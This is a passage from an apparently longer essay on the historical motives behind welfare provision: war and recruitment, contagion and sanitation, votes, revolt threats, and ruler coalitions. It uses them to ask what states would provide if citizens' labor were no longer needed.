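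The committee opposed giving children a right to meals from the state. It preferred that charities pay for the food and schools organize the meals, with public money used only as a last resort and neglectful parents prosecuted. It warned against the "somewhat dangerous doctrine" that free education implied free meals. If its members had been thinking mainly of the army, they would have had less reason to worry that free meals would make parents irresponsible.

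The committee's case for medical inspection was also largely about schooling. Doctors would find children whose eyesight, hearing or general health kept them from learning, advise on ventilation and the length of lessons, and help prevent epidemics. Military aims are clearest in the proposals for older boys, who were to attend evening classes with drill and physical exercise. The committee hoped this would prepare them to bear arms with little further training, and suggested teaching some to use a rifle.

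The labor movement then took up school meals. In January 1905, the trade unions and the body that became the Labour Party each held a conference on the subject (Gillard, 2019, background notes to the *Fitzroy Report*). After the 1906 election, a new Labour member, W. T. Wilson, introduced the bill that became law that December.

Members of Parliament debating the school meals bill argued about hunger and money. Harold Cox cited a select committee's finding that late hours, insanitary surroundings and work outside school often explained the unhealthy looks that people blamed on lack of food (Hansard, 1906). At a later stage, according to Hansard, Charles Masterman noted that with one exception the bill allowed no public money for the food itself. These exchanges don't rule out military arguments elsewhere in the debates. But the act let local authorities provide meals without requiring them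 to, and by 1910–11 fewer than a third did so, which makes a military purpose seem less likely.

Fred Jowett moved a bill to widen the provision of meals in March 1914, when few people expected a war that summer (Hansard 1914). Parliament extended the authorities' powers on August 7, three days after Britain entered the First World War, so this date, too, can mislead by suggesting that the idea began with the war.

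The Boer War helped the case for school meals by making the government ask about poor children's health and by giving reformers an official platform. But the argument for meals came mostly from compulsory schooling, so a state that stopped requiring children to attend school would lose one of its reasons to feed them.

The military argument was more prominent during the First World War, when Britain did draft its young men. An official report estimated that the neglect of public health had deprived the army of more than a million soldiers. Prime Minister David Lloyd George, referring to the army's medical grades, said, "You cannot maintain an A-1 empire with a C-3 population." Britain established a Ministry of Health in 1919.

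### Japan's welfare ministry and American school lunches

Japan offers better evidence that an army could get health care for civilians. After 40 percent of young men failed the draft examination in 1935, senior officers and the Army Ministry proposed a ministry of health. Following intense military lobbying, the government created one in 1938, according to Starke, or in 1937, according to some other accounts. National health insurance followed in 1938, and public pensions came later.

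Japan had no labor movement strong enough to force such measures on the government, so the army's role is easier to see than in Britain. But Japan was already at war with China, and the government needed civilians' cooperation as well as fitter recruits. The pensions, for example, can't have been meant to improve recruits' health.

In the United States, nearly half of the industrial workers called up during the Second World War were unfit for service. In the National School Lunch Act of 1946, Congress described federal aid for school meals as "a measure of national security" and, in the same sentence, as a way to encourage Americans to eat more of the country's farm produce. The federal government had been sending surplus food to schools since the 1930s. Farmers therefore had a reason to support the program whether or not the army needed fitter men.

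### Loyalty and factory labor during war

Once a war starts, a government needs soldiers to keep fighting and workers to keep making shells. But it has little money to spare, and in many of the countries with records, social spending stagnated or fell during the world wars. Governments often offered rights and promises instead.

In 1916, Germany required men aged 17 to 60 to work for the war effort. In return, workers gained some welfare benefits, committees in large firms and seats on arbitration boards. Employers and the state also accepted trade unions as negotiating partners for the first time. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg acknowledged that "we cannot win the war against the working class". The unions could bargain because they could shut down factories that the army depended on.

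During the Second World War, governments competed to promise their citizens more welfare. In November 1942, Britain published the Beveridge Report, a plan for social insurance after the war. Officials in Nazi Germany had translated it for internal use by April 1943, and Nazi propaganda promised the biggest welfare state in the world. President Franklin Roosevelt proposed rights to medical care, housing and education in 1944, but Congress enacted only part of what he wanted. While the war was still going on, Canada introduced federal unemployment insurance, in 1940, and Australia added widows' pensions, child payments and unemployment benefits.

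The historian Götz Aly argues that the Nazi regime also bought support with benefits for soldiers' families and other Germans it counted as part of the national community. It paid for them partly by robbing Jews and occupied countries. Meanwhile, it brutally exploited millions of forced laborers. The regime needed both groups' labor, but it provided for the group whose loyalty it also needed.

### What governments owed afterward

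After the First World War, Germany spent heavily on people who were of no further use to its army. It had 1.5 million disabled veterans, half a million war widows and almost 2 million orphans, and Starke reports that support for veterans took as much as 20 percent of the young republic's budget.

These people had a claim on the state because of what they had already given. Governments also had reason to fear them, because millions of men with military training were coming home to look for work. Ministers in several countries worried about revolution. At the end of the war, Britain introduced a temporary payment for unemployed former soldiers and extended it to civilians. It created near-universal unemployment insurance in 1920, partly because the government feared what would happen when the payments stopped. Austria converted a similar emergency benefit into permanent insurance the same year.

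American veterans of the Second World War received income support, and the GI Bill of 1944 also offered 7.8 million of them college or vocational training. The training built human capital, but the men had finished their service, so the treasury stood to gain more from it than the army did.

War also helped many people gain the vote. After so many poorer men had fought and so many women had worked in war industries, governments found it hard to keep excluding them from elections. Once they could vote, they could defend benefits that governments had granted out of fear and might otherwise have withdrawn.

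### Spending in 18 countries

Herbert Obinger and Carina Schmitt (2018) ran the main statistical test, studying 18 Western countries between 1950 and 1980. They built an index of how severely the Second World War had affected each country, based on the length of its involvement, its casualties, its economic gains or losses, and whether fighting took place on its territory. They tested, year by year, whether countries with a higher score spent more on welfare.

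According to Starke's summary, each extra point on the index, about the difference between Norway and Italy, raised social spending by 1.14 percentage points of GDP. That was roughly an eighth of average social spending in the early 1950s, which was 8.5 percent of GDP.

The effect lasted about 25 years. Obinger, Schmitt and Seelkopf (2022) show in *Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State* that it was statistically significant until the late 1960s and had virtually disappeared by 1980. Part of the effect was compensation for war victims. In 1950, this support ranged from nothing to more than 30 percent of a country's social spending, and 35 years after the war it still made up almost 10 percent in some countries. The payments shrank as the victims died.

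Each year's comparison covered only eighteen countries, which is few for separating the effect of war from five other influences: income, trade, the share of elderly people, the strength of left-wing parties in government and the age of the welfare state. Several of the countries that suffered most, including Germany, Austria and Belgium, had founded social insurance early and already spent more before the war. Adjusting for the age of the welfare state should remove some of that difference, but perhaps not all.

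The timing of welfare laws across countries also supports the link between war and welfare. Obinger and colleagues found that 15 Western countries introduced or reformed unemployment benefits most often just after the First World War, and family allowances just after the Second. Other studies they cite found that severe wars led to more welfare legislation, but that taking part in a war was not enough.

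Starke notes that social spending kept rising after the effect faded, but for other reasons.

### Guns, butter and other explanations

Military rivalry often reduces welfare just before and during a war, because money spent on tanks is not available for clinics. Over longer periods, Starke finds little evidence of a strong trade-off in Western countries during the Cold War and after. Governments could afford both because they were collecting much more tax. Britain's top rate of income tax rose from 8.3 percent before the First World War to 60 percent in 1920, and the top American rate rose from 7 to 77 percent during the war. Taxes introduced for a war often remained afterward, and governments could then spend the money on other things.

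A stronger objection is that economic growth, trade unions and left-wing parties explain more of the growth of welfare than war does. Obinger, in *Military and Welfare State*, acknowledges that scholars mainly attribute the welfare state to industrialization, the labor movement and mass democracy, and presents war as a neglected additional cause. Sweden stayed neutral in both world wars and still built one of the most generous welfare systems. The historian David Edgerton argues that it is largely a myth that the Second World War created Britain's welfare state, because much of the country's national insurance system already existed. The main addition in the 1940s was health services.

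These explanations overlap. The First World War strengthened unions and widened the vote, so an analysis that holds left-wing power constant may miss some of war's influence. But wartime bargaining worked best where workers had already organized. The evidence therefore suggests that war strongly influenced when many programs began, but had less influence on how generous they eventually became.

### Children, mothers and young men

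An army has an interest in the health of only part of the population, including boys who will become soldiers and women who may give birth to them. French politicians feared that Germany's larger population would overwhelm their country, and this fear helped bring in tax relief for families, public health measures and family allowances. In Sweden, Gunnar and Alva Myrdal used conservatives' worries about the falling birth rate in the 1930s to argue for social democratic reforms. Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany also paid families to have children for openly military reasons.

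Older people gain little from the military motive for welfare unless they are veterans or have lost someone in a war. A ministry concerned only with recruits might pay for midwives, school dinners and tuberculosis treatment for young men, but it would have no reason to treat a 70-year-old's cancer. Even its spending on children depends on the army needing most of them later.

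## Disease that spreads from poor to rich

A 70-year-old is of no use to an army, but he can still infect other people with cholera or tuberculosis. A rich household's risk of catching such diseases depends partly on how many of its neighbors have them, so spending money on the neighbors' water, sewers or vaccines also protects the household, whether or not the neighbors have jobs. But rich people can also protect only themselves, and they have often preferred to.

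### Protecting everyone or only oneself

Suppose a town has 1,000 rich households and a poor district without clean water. Each rich household has a 5 percent risk of a serious infection each year, and an infection does 20,000 worth of harm. Piping clean water to the poor district would cut that risk to 1 percent and cost 400,000 a year, or 400 per rich household. A rich household could instead pay to protect only itself, which would cut its risk to 2 percent.

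| What the household does | Yearly cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pays its share to protect everyone | 400 | 1% | 200 | 600 |
| Protects only itself, at a high price | 700 | 2% | 400 | 1,100 |
| Protects only itself, at a low price | 50 | 2% | 400 | 450 |

The household does best to support the public scheme if private protection means keeping a second house in the country, which costs 700 a year. If a company will pipe clean water to its street for 50, the household does best to protect only itself, because the public scheme would then lower its risk by just one more percentage point. That reduction is worth 200 to the household, but the scheme would cost it 400.

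The household might change its mind if the scheme became cheaper. Once water mains run under most of the town, extending them to the poor district might cost each rich household only 150, less than the 200 it would gain.

None of these figures depends on what the poor produce. The gain belongs in *V* in the ruler's spending condition, so it would remain if the ruler no longer needed labor. The figures do depend on how much contact rich and poor have, because contact affects the initial risk.

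### Why the rich had to be made to pay

Even when the public scheme is worth 400 to every rich household, none has much reason to pay voluntarily. A household that kept its 400 would reduce the budget by a thousandth and be almost as well protected. In *Zorg en de staat* (1989), a revised version of *In Care of the State* (1988), the Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan argues that this problem shaped the growth of public health, schooling and poor relief. Poverty threatened the rich as a group, so any joint effort to contain its effects also helped rich people who had contributed nothing. The rich could solve this problem only by trusting one another or by having an authority force everyone to pay.

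Cholera made the shared danger obvious. In 1832 it killed 18,000 people in England and about as many in Paris alone. City authorities cleared filth from the worst slums and washed the streets, but de Swaan writes that they let these measures lapse as soon as the outbreak ended. They dissolved the new health boards or stripped them of their powers, and did the same after the epidemic of 1849.

Families who could afford it moved to cleaner districts. They subscribed to piped water and sewers there, mainly for comfort, and many seem to have been drawn by the flush toilet. The supplier could refuse to connect anyone who did not pay, so it did not need to force anyone to subscribe. Landlords in older districts, who would have had to pay for these services, resisted them. In England their party became known as the "dirty party".

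The networks gradually spread until only a few districts, mostly old and poor, were still unconnected. By then it cost relatively little to connect them, and city governments made connection compulsory and charged everyone. De Swaan concludes that the arguments for this work came from fear of epidemics, but that private demand did more to determine when and where the pipes were laid.

Segregation thus helped the rich cooperate, because neighbors with similar incomes could agree on what to buy. It also let them exclude the poor, who now lived elsewhere. De Swaan drew on other scholars' histories of five countries and chose not to consult primary sources, so his account needs testing against the records of particular cities.

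### Parisian landlords and the sewers

*Sewers' diffusion and the decline of mortality* (Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal, 2016) uses Paris's unusually good records to follow the city's 80 neighborhoods from the 1880s to the First World War. In 1886 the city began to let landlords connect their buildings' waste pipes directly to the sewers. By 1895 it had laid 85 percent of the sewers' total length, but only 10 percent of buildings were connected.

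The main obstacle was the cost to landlords. They had to refit the building and pay 60 francs a year for each connected pipe, or 30 francs for cheap buildings, when the average apartment rented for about 300 francs. Tenants on the Champs-Élysées, where rents averaged 3,200 francs, would pay enough extra to cover the expense, but tenants in Charonne, where rents averaged 179 francs, could not.

The city could have taxed the rich to connect the poor. It did make connection compulsory in 1894, but landlords fought the rule in court and in politics, and in practice it applied only to new buildings. Ten years later, half of the city's buildings were still unconnected, and connection rates had remained higher in rich neighborhoods throughout.

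The delay probably caused many deaths. Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal estimate that when the share of connected buildings rose by 28 percentage points, life expectancy at age one rose by about a year. If poor districts had reached their 1928 level of connections by 1900, their residents could have expected to live about three years longer. The estimate is no longer statistically significant when the model allows each neighborhood its own steady trend, so other gradual improvements could explain part of the gain.

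Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal doubt that Parisians seriously worried about catching diseases from their neighbors, since such a fear would have produced more pressure for compulsory sewers. They infer this from people's inaction, and one of their statistical tests relies on that inference. But rich Parisians had cheap protection. By the mid-1880s most homes received spring water by aqueduct, so sewage from a poor street was unlikely to reach a rich family's drinking water.

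### British voters and sanitary taxes

In England and Wales, elected town councils decided how much to spend on water, sewers and streets, and had to raise most of the money from local taxes. *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* (Chapman, 2024) compared 150 towns between 1867 and 1900. The share of men who could vote varied widely between towns, partly because local officials applied the rules differently.

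Councils spent most when about half of adult men could vote. They spent less both when only richer men had the vote and when many poor men had it. Towns with the widest male franchise spent less than towns at the peak, by as much as a quarter of a typical town's spending. After national reforms of 1869 to 1878, spending also grew more slowly in towns where the reforms had given more poor people the vote.

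Chapman's explanation is that the rich feared high taxes, while the poor needed the money for more urgent things, such as food. An earlier study of 55 towns had found the opposite pattern, with the lowest spending in the middle. Chapman repeated its analysis and traced the difference to his larger and more complete set of towns.

He did not measure how much people feared infection. But if that fear had strongly motivated the rich, the towns they controlled should have been among the biggest spenders. The poor did not reliably vote for clean water and sewers either, though they stood to gain the most from them.

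### Hamburg's unfiltered water

Hamburg's elites put off filtering the water supply, which would have protected their own city. The city had built Germany's first modern waterworks by 1849, after a great fire, and had plans to filter the water as early as 1852. It still had no filters in 1892, when cholera arrived and the waterworks spread contaminated river water through the city. Neighboring Altona took its water from the same river but filtered it, and escaped the outbreak, as Gallardo-Albarrán (2024) notes in *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective*.

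Hamburg depended on trade, and its merchants had much to lose from quarantines. In his study of German waterworks, Gallardo-Albarrán writes that this interest led them to favor the miasma theory, which held that disease came from the foul air around filth. Under that theory, holding ships in port was pointless, and there was little reason to think that clear-looking water was deadly. Fear of infection gives people a reason to pay for prevention only if they believe it will work, and Hamburg's elites had a financial reason to doubt that it would.

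Gallardo-Albarrán attributes much of the investment in waterworks elsewhere in Germany to industrialists who wanted healthy workers and a reliable water supply for their factories. Fear of infection from poor districts may also have contributed.

### Mixed streets in American cities

American cities provide better evidence that contagion can help people whom those in power despise. In the early twentieth century, Southern officials denied Black residents the vote and gave their children inferior schools, but many cities extended water and sewer lines to Black households. The economic historian Werner Troesken argued in *Water, Race, and Disease* (2004) that white officials did this largely to protect white people. Black and white families often lived close together, so it was hard to lay pipes for only one group, and waste from an unconnected house endangered everyone nearby.

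In a 1909 survey of US cities cited by Gallardo-Albarrán, more than half had connected at least 95 percent of their residents to water systems. This could be because rich and poor lived close together, which made infection more likely and excluding the poor more expensive. Both effects would weaken if the groups lived farther apart.

Living close together did not guarantee that everyone got clean water. New York had a cholera outbreak in 1866, about 25 years after an aqueduct first brought clean water to the city, partly because many poor residents would not pay to be connected.

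### How many lives clean water saved

Early research probably overstated how much clean water alone did to reduce deaths. In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller attributed about half of the fall in infant deaths in large American cities between 1900 and 1936 to filtering and chlorinating water. In 2022 Anderson and colleagues corrected errors in the dates and death rates, and the estimated effect of filtration shrank by more than 90 percent. When they added more cities and more kinds of public health measures to the analysis, they found that filtration reduced infant mortality by 11 to 12 percent. Gallardo-Albarrán, who reviews this work, puts the usual effect of water and sanitation projects at 10 to 30 percent.

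Water and sewers together reduced child mortality more than either did alone. In Massachusetts, the combination explains about a third of the fall in child mortality between 1880 and 1920. In 99 German cities, Gallardo-Albarrán found that waterworks accounted for only 8 percent of the fall in infant mortality from 1877 to 1913. In a smaller group of German cities, water and sewers together accounted for about 25 percent.

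Estimates for England and Wales vary more. *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861–1900* (Chapman, 2017) attributed 22 to 25 percent of the decline in urban deaths to infrastructure spending. Towns with the worst health often invested most, which could hide some of the benefit. When Chapman tried to correct for this by using each town's investment in the previous decade to predict its current level, the estimate rose to as much as 60 percent. The correction works only if the earlier spending had no separate effect on later deaths.

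These figures cover everyone in a city, including people who had just received clean water or sewers. The contagion motive depends on a smaller number that historians have rarely measured, the illnesses avoided by households that were already connected. Modern evidence from India suggests that this number can still be large, since poor sanitation among neighbors greatly reduces infants' chances of survival there. But a benefit to neighbors gives them a reason to pay only if they know about it and cannot get it more cheaply another way.

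### COVID-19 and vaccine funding

COVID-19 spread through the air, so it was harder to escape by moving to a better district. In 2021 the US government offered free vaccines to everyone in the country, including people without health insurance or legal residence. It did not pay for all their other medical care, so contagion probably influenced the decision. But the government also wanted people back at work, and voters wanted the pandemic to end, so it is unclear whether fear of infection alone would have led to free vaccines.

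Vaccination also gave people less reason to fear unvaccinated neighbors, because the vaccines were better at preventing severe illness than at stopping people from infecting others. The federal program that later paid for uninsured adults' shots ended in August 2024.

Rich countries vaccinated their own people against COVID-19 first. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. By then the Omicron variant, which scientists in southern Africa had identified in November, was spreading around the world. The danger from infections abroad had not been enough to make rich governments share early doses widely.

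In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., as US health secretary, said the country would stop funding Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries, until Gavi regained public trust. That August his department began to cancel 22 projects worth almost $500 million to develop mRNA vaccines, which use the same technology as the main American COVID-19 shots. Kennedy had questioned the safety of vaccines that Gavi supplied and the effectiveness of mRNA vaccines. As in Hamburg, the danger of infection did not persuade an official who rejected the usual medical advice on preventing it.

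### If the poor no longer came to work

A rich household could catch its poorer neighbors' infections, so it would still have a reason to prevent them even if nobody needed those neighbors' labor. It might pay for their vaccines, clean water and tuberculosis treatment. It would not have this reason to pay for their pensions or for treatment of cancer or diabetes, which it cannot catch from them. Schooling would protect the household only where it taught hygiene or persuaded parents to have their children vaccinated.

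Even the reason to prevent infections could weaken if labor were no longer needed, because work brings rich and poor together. De Swaan points out that nineteenth-century segregation increased traffic between districts, since people had to cross the city to reach factories, shops and offices. Families that employed a cook or a nursemaid had even closer contact with the poor. If machines did this work, rich people could live farther from the poor and meet them less often. Suppose this alone reduced a rich household's risk in the example above from 5 percent to 2 percent. Doing nothing would then cost the household 400 a year in expected harm, compared with 600 for helping to protect everyone.

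Cities can leave many poor people without sewer connections or water at home for a long time, even while depending on their labor. Gallardo-Albarrán cites international estimates that only 32 percent of India's urban population had a sewer connection in 2022. Calcutta began building modern sewers in 1875, but only 17 percent of its residents had water in their own homes in a survey from 2019 to 2021.

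Distance protects people less against diseases that mosquitoes carry or that spread through the air wherever people travel. The rich would have the most lasting reason to pay for preventing these diseases, unless they could buy a vaccine that protected them even if everyone else were infected.

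## Votes, revolt and loyalty as reasons to provide

Many governments pay to treat poor people's heart disease, even though this doesn't protect the rich from infection. They may do so because poor people vote. Those who can't vote might still join a revolt, or belong to a group that keeps the ruler in office. In each case the government gains political support, which counts toward *V* in the ruler's spending condition and isn't directly connected to anyone's work, although people's power to remove a government may depend on their work.

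### Voters who gain from redistribution

In a model that the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published in 1981, everyone pays the same share of income in tax and receives an equal share of the revenue. Each person gains

*t* × (average income − own income)

where *t* is the tax rate. Most people earn less than the average, because a few very high incomes pull it up, so a majority gains from some tax. Voters stop short of taxing everything because high taxes discourage work and leave less to share.

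In a simple model of voting, people want more income support when their labor loses its value. Suppose five people earn 10, 20, 30, 60 and 180, an average of 60. A 20 percent tax, shared equally, gives each of them 12. The middle voter, who earns 30, pays 6 and so gains 6. If labor is no longer needed and the richest person, who owns the machines, receives the whole 300, the same tax still gives everyone 12, but the middle voter pays nothing and gains the full 12. He also has less reason to keep the tax low because it no longer discourages work, though the owner might respond to a higher tax by moving the machines abroad.

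Poor voters might not want more schooling. Paglayan cites a survey experiment in Brazil in which poor voters preferred cash to education spending because they had more urgent needs.

### Concessions to people who might revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites give up wealth and power when the poor could otherwise take them. In a simplified version of their argument, a revolt destroys a share μ of output and succeeds with probability *p*. If it succeeds, the poor, who are a share λ of the population, divide what is left. If it fails, they get nothing. To prevent a revolt, the elite must make sure that each poor person has at least

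*p* × (1 − μ) × average income / λ

If average income is 100, nine people in ten are poor and a revolt would destroy 40 percent of output, each poor person must have about 67 × *p* to be deterred from revolting, where *p* is the chance that a revolt succeeds. At an even chance, that is about 33. The elite has to add only 3 if wages already provide 30, but the whole 33 if labor is unneeded and wages are zero. If better policing cuts the chance of success to one in twenty, about 3 is enough even without wages. Losing their wages gives poor people more reason to revolt, but they get concessions only if a revolt could succeed.

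Governments can easily break promises made under threat of revolt once the threat has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why elites in several European countries extended the vote in the nineteenth century instead of just offering benefits. A law that lets the poor vote for the next government is harder to reverse than a benefit.

Mass protest has been more dangerous to rulers in some periods than in others. *Only a moment in time* (Dahl et al., 2026) found that protest's effect on transitions to democracy changed more over time than the effects of other commonly cited causes did.

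### Paying the supporters a ruler needs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors observe that every leader, elected or not, needs the support of some group to stay in office. This group, which they call the winning coalition, may be half the voters or a few hundred officers and officials. Its size affects whether the leader provides public services or private favors.

Suppose a ruler of a million people has 1,000,000 to spend on staying in power. He could spend it on clinics and vaccines worth 5 to every resident, or divide it as cash among the supporters he needs. If he needs 1,000 supporters, each would get 1,000, and he has no reason to build clinics. If he needs 500,000, each would get only 2, and the clinics win him more support. He switches from cash to clinics once he needs more than 200,000 supporters, because each share of the cash is then worth less than 5.

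A dictator's coalition can include the poor. Paglayan cites research by Stephen Kosack on Ghana, Brazil and Taiwan, where autocrats who came to power by organizing the poor expanded primary schooling the most.

Pensions suit a ruler who wants to keep particular groups loyal for a long time. Carl Henrik Knutsen and Magnus Rasmussen (2018) argue that a dictator's supporters can't rely on his promises, because he may stop paying them once he feels secure. A pension system makes the promise more believable because it has its own law, offices and contribution records, and abolishing it would anger everyone who has paid in. It also gives supporters a stake in the regime, since a new government might not honor their claims. The ruler can limit pensions to occupations such as soldiers, civil servants or workers in large factories, and leave out peasants. Knutsen and Rasmussen find that autocracies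 with pension programs were less likely to collapse.

Such a pension goes to people who have stopped working, but the ruler is buying the loyalty of those who still serve him. If he no longer needed officers or clerks, he would have little reason to promise new pensions. He might keep paying the existing ones to avoid making enemies.

### Schools came before the vote

In *Growing Public* (2004), the economic historian Peter Lindert argued that the spread of voting rights did much to produce mass primary schooling. He studied 21 countries between 1880 and 1930. Paglayan finds signs that democratization raised enrollment in those countries, but even there, most of the growth came before democratization.

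Her own data cover 109 countries and almost two centuries. In Europe and Latin America, central governments began to fund, run or regulate primary schools on average 107 years before their countries first became democratic. Across all the countries that democratized, about 70 percent of children were already in primary school just before the change. The early figures are rough because only nine countries in the larger of her two datasets have actual enrollment records from before 1870.

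Earlier studies found large effects of democracy because they compared each country only with its own past. When Paglayan makes the same comparison, democracy seems to raise primary enrollment by 30 percentage points. But enrollment was also rising in countries that stayed autocratic. Once she accounts for that worldwide rise, the estimate drops to −2.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

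This average covers countries with different results. The table combines her estimates, in percentage points, for countries where most children were not yet in primary school when democracy arrived and for countries where most already were.

| Measure of democracy | Primary, most not yet enrolled | Primary, most already enrolled | Secondary, most already enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open elections and limits on the executive | +5.3 | −3.3 | +8.1 |
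| Competitive elections and votes for most men | +8.0 | −1.7 | +6.0 |
| Votes for all men | +15.7 | +5.5 | +1.4 |

The first figure in the table is not statistically significant, but the two below it are. Democracies tended to provide primary schools where most families lacked them, and to expand secondary schools where most families already had primary ones. Chile and Uruguay, for example, were similar in wealth and history, and both first became democratic in the early twentieth century. Primary enrollment then rose considerably in Chile, where most children were still not in primary school half a century after the school law of 1860, but barely rose in Uruguay, where most already were.

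Only a quarter of the countries that democratized were in Chile's position. The other new democracies did little for children still out of primary school, even when there were many of them. Voting therefore seems to protect a majority better than a poor minority. If machines replaced only some workers, those workers might be too few for elected politicians to worry about, but politicians would need their votes if machines replaced most workers.

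Paglayan's results are about the expansion of schooling, but a state that stopped needing labor would be deciding whether to keep schools it already had. Voters who did little to create a school system might still punish a government that closed it. Dictators don't seem to have closed schools. Primary enrollment tended to grow faster after a country returned from democracy to autocracy, but those rulers still needed workers and soldiers.

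### Similar pensions with and without elections

Voters' demands may not explain most income support, because democracies don't seem to spend more on it than dictatorships do. In *Social Security and Democracy*, Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2001) compared countries with similar economies and populations and found that democracy made little difference to the size of public pension budgets or to how governments divided them. If anything, democracies spent slightly less of their GDP on pensions. In 2004 the same economists reported that education and other social spending were also similar. Democracies and dictatorships differed much more in how they treated opponents, with dictatorships more likely to use torture and censor the press.

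A democracy and a dictatorship can spend the same share of GDP on pensions for different reasons. The democracy may pay because old people vote, and the dictatorship because it wants the loyalty of the army and civil service. The comparison therefore shows that governments can have enough reason to pay pensions without votes, but not that votes are unimportant. It also doesn't show who receives the money, since one country may cover everyone and another only government employees.

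### Whether democracies keep people healthier

The evidence that votes matter is stronger for health than for schools or pensions. Kudamatsu (2012), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, used surveys that asked women in 28 countries when each of their children was born and whether the child had died. Eleven of the countries became democratic in the 1990s. He compared babies born to the same mother before and after the change, so the result can't be due to a different kind of woman having children later. Infant mortality fell by about 12 deaths per 1,000 births, an eighth of the average rate.

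Kudamatsu's 2007 working paper, the first version of the study, put the fall at 1.8 points. The fall was larger for babies whose mothers had no education or did not belong to the former dictator's ethnic group, the people one would expect a dictator to neglect. More uneducated women received maternity care, while households did not become noticeably richer. But other things could have changed at the same time. For example, new democracies tend to receive more foreign aid.

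Results for the whole world are less consistent. *Where has democracy helped the poor?* (Ramos, Flores and Ross, 2020) compared child deaths after 61 transitions to democracy with projections of each country's earlier trend. The average effect was close to zero. Deaths were lower than projected in 21 countries, higher in 8, and not measurably different in 32. Madagascar had 29 percent fewer child deaths than projected, and Chile almost 50 percent more. The Chilean figure assumes that child deaths would have kept falling at the same pace under the dictatorship, but that pace is harder to sustain once a country has prevented the deaths that are easiest to prevent. Ramos and colleagues could not explain the differences between countries by income, corruption, state capacity, press freedom, aid or war.

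Adults may gain more than children do. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) compared each of 15 countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 with a weighted average of countries that stayed autocratic. It excluded deaths from HIV because donors paid for much of the treatment under both kinds of government. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15 was 3 percent higher in the new democracies than in the matched autocracies. For someone with 55 years left to live, that is about 20 extra months.

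In a separate analysis of 170 countries, Bollyky and colleagues added up each country's years of democracy, giving more weight to years when it was more democratic. This total explained 22 percent of the changes in a country's death rate from heart disease and strokes, compared with 12 percent for GDP per person. The democracy total explained only about 3 percent of the changes for HIV and 4 percent for malaria and neglected tropical diseases.

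Heart disease is not contagious, and in 2016 nearly six in ten people who died of cardiovascular disease in low- and middle-income countries were 70 or older. A government that wanted only workers, soldiers or protection from infection would have had little reason to treat them. If democracy did reduce these deaths, elections give governments one of the few reasons to provide personal medical care for old people. But the evidence is correlational, and countries that stay democratic for decades differ from others in many ways that a statistical model may miss.

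Autocrats can also provide health care for reasons other than votes or labor. Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each raised life expectancy by ten years or more between 1996 and 2016, although the opposition had no chance of winning elections. All four received heavy support from foreign donors, who concentrated on infections and on mothers and young children. That may be why democracies had a clearer advantage in treating chronic diseases, which received little aid.

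Time could explain some of the disagreement between these studies. *The Influence of Democracy on Health Outcomes* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, concludes that the gains come mainly from long experience of democracy, because accountable institutions take years to develop. Most of the transitions that Ramos and colleagues studied were too recent to test this. But the babies in Kudamatsu's study and the adults in Bollyky and colleagues' study began to benefit almost immediately.

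### Having a vote and being able to enforce it

Kudamatsu found in a working paper that infant deaths did not fall in countries where the dictator held multiparty elections and won. He suggests that a dictator who agrees to an election usually knows he can win, through popularity or fraud, so he doesn't have to change his policies.

Bollyky and colleagues found something similar when they removed one element of democracy at a time from their measure. Without free and fair elections, the measure no longer had a statistically significant association with deaths from heart disease, tuberculosis or road accidents. Removing the right to vote made no such difference, but this doesn't mean that the right is worthless. By the 1980s most dictatorships also let nearly all adults vote, so the right did little to distinguish them from democracies.

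Voting gives citizens power only if a government that loses an election leaves office and officials carry out the winner's policies. Several things can make them do so, and some depend on citizens' labor more than others.

Strikes work only when workers' labor is needed. If a president ignores an election result, workers can shut down ports, offices and power stations, but not if machines run them. People can also threaten to withhold taxes, but if most revenue came from a few owners of machines, everyone else would lose that influence. A state funded by oil would not need even the owners' taxes.

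Soldiers and police matter most when a government tries to stay in power by force. Ordinary recruits have friends and relatives in the crowd and may side with it, as many members of France's National Guard, a citizen militia, did in the early 1830s. A ruler with automated weapons would need the loyalty of only the people who controlled them. This would shrink what Bueno de Mesquita calls the winning coalition, the supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, and the ruler could do better by paying them than by funding clinics for everyone.

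Other checks on a government do not depend directly on the population's work. Rival politicians want the office for themselves, judges can rule against the government, and foreign states can cut off aid. In the early 1990s, Western donors' reluctance to fund dictatorships helped force many African rulers to accept multiparty elections. But judges need someone to carry out their rulings, and a ruler with enough income of his own can do without aid. Crowds can block streets and occupy buildings whether or not anyone needs their labor, but a government that no longer needs them at work can wait longer for them to go home.

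Retired people in rich democracies show that voters can secure pensions and medical care without working. But their states still need other people's work and taxes, so this does not show that a government would respect election results if it needed almost nobody's labor.

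## Oil-funded states: what the cross-country statistics show

Oil-funded states are the closest existing test of what governments provide when they don't depend on their citizens' work, because oil production can pay for a government while employing very few citizens. The government loses most of the tax revenue it would otherwise gain from educating people and keeping them healthy, but employers still want capable workers.

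Studies of oil states measure different outcomes, such as government spending, years of schooling and child survival, and a result for one outcome may not hold for another. Cross-country studies rarely measure how much pupils learn. Neither spending nor years of schooling is a good substitute, since Paglayan found that both were only weakly correlated with pupils' mathematics scores.

### Natural wealth and schooling

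*Natural Resources, Education and Economic Development* (Gylfason, 2000) compared about 90 countries by the share of their national wealth held in natural capital. Natural capital is the estimated value of land, forests, oil and minerals. The rest of national wealth is physical capital, such as buildings and machines, and human capital.

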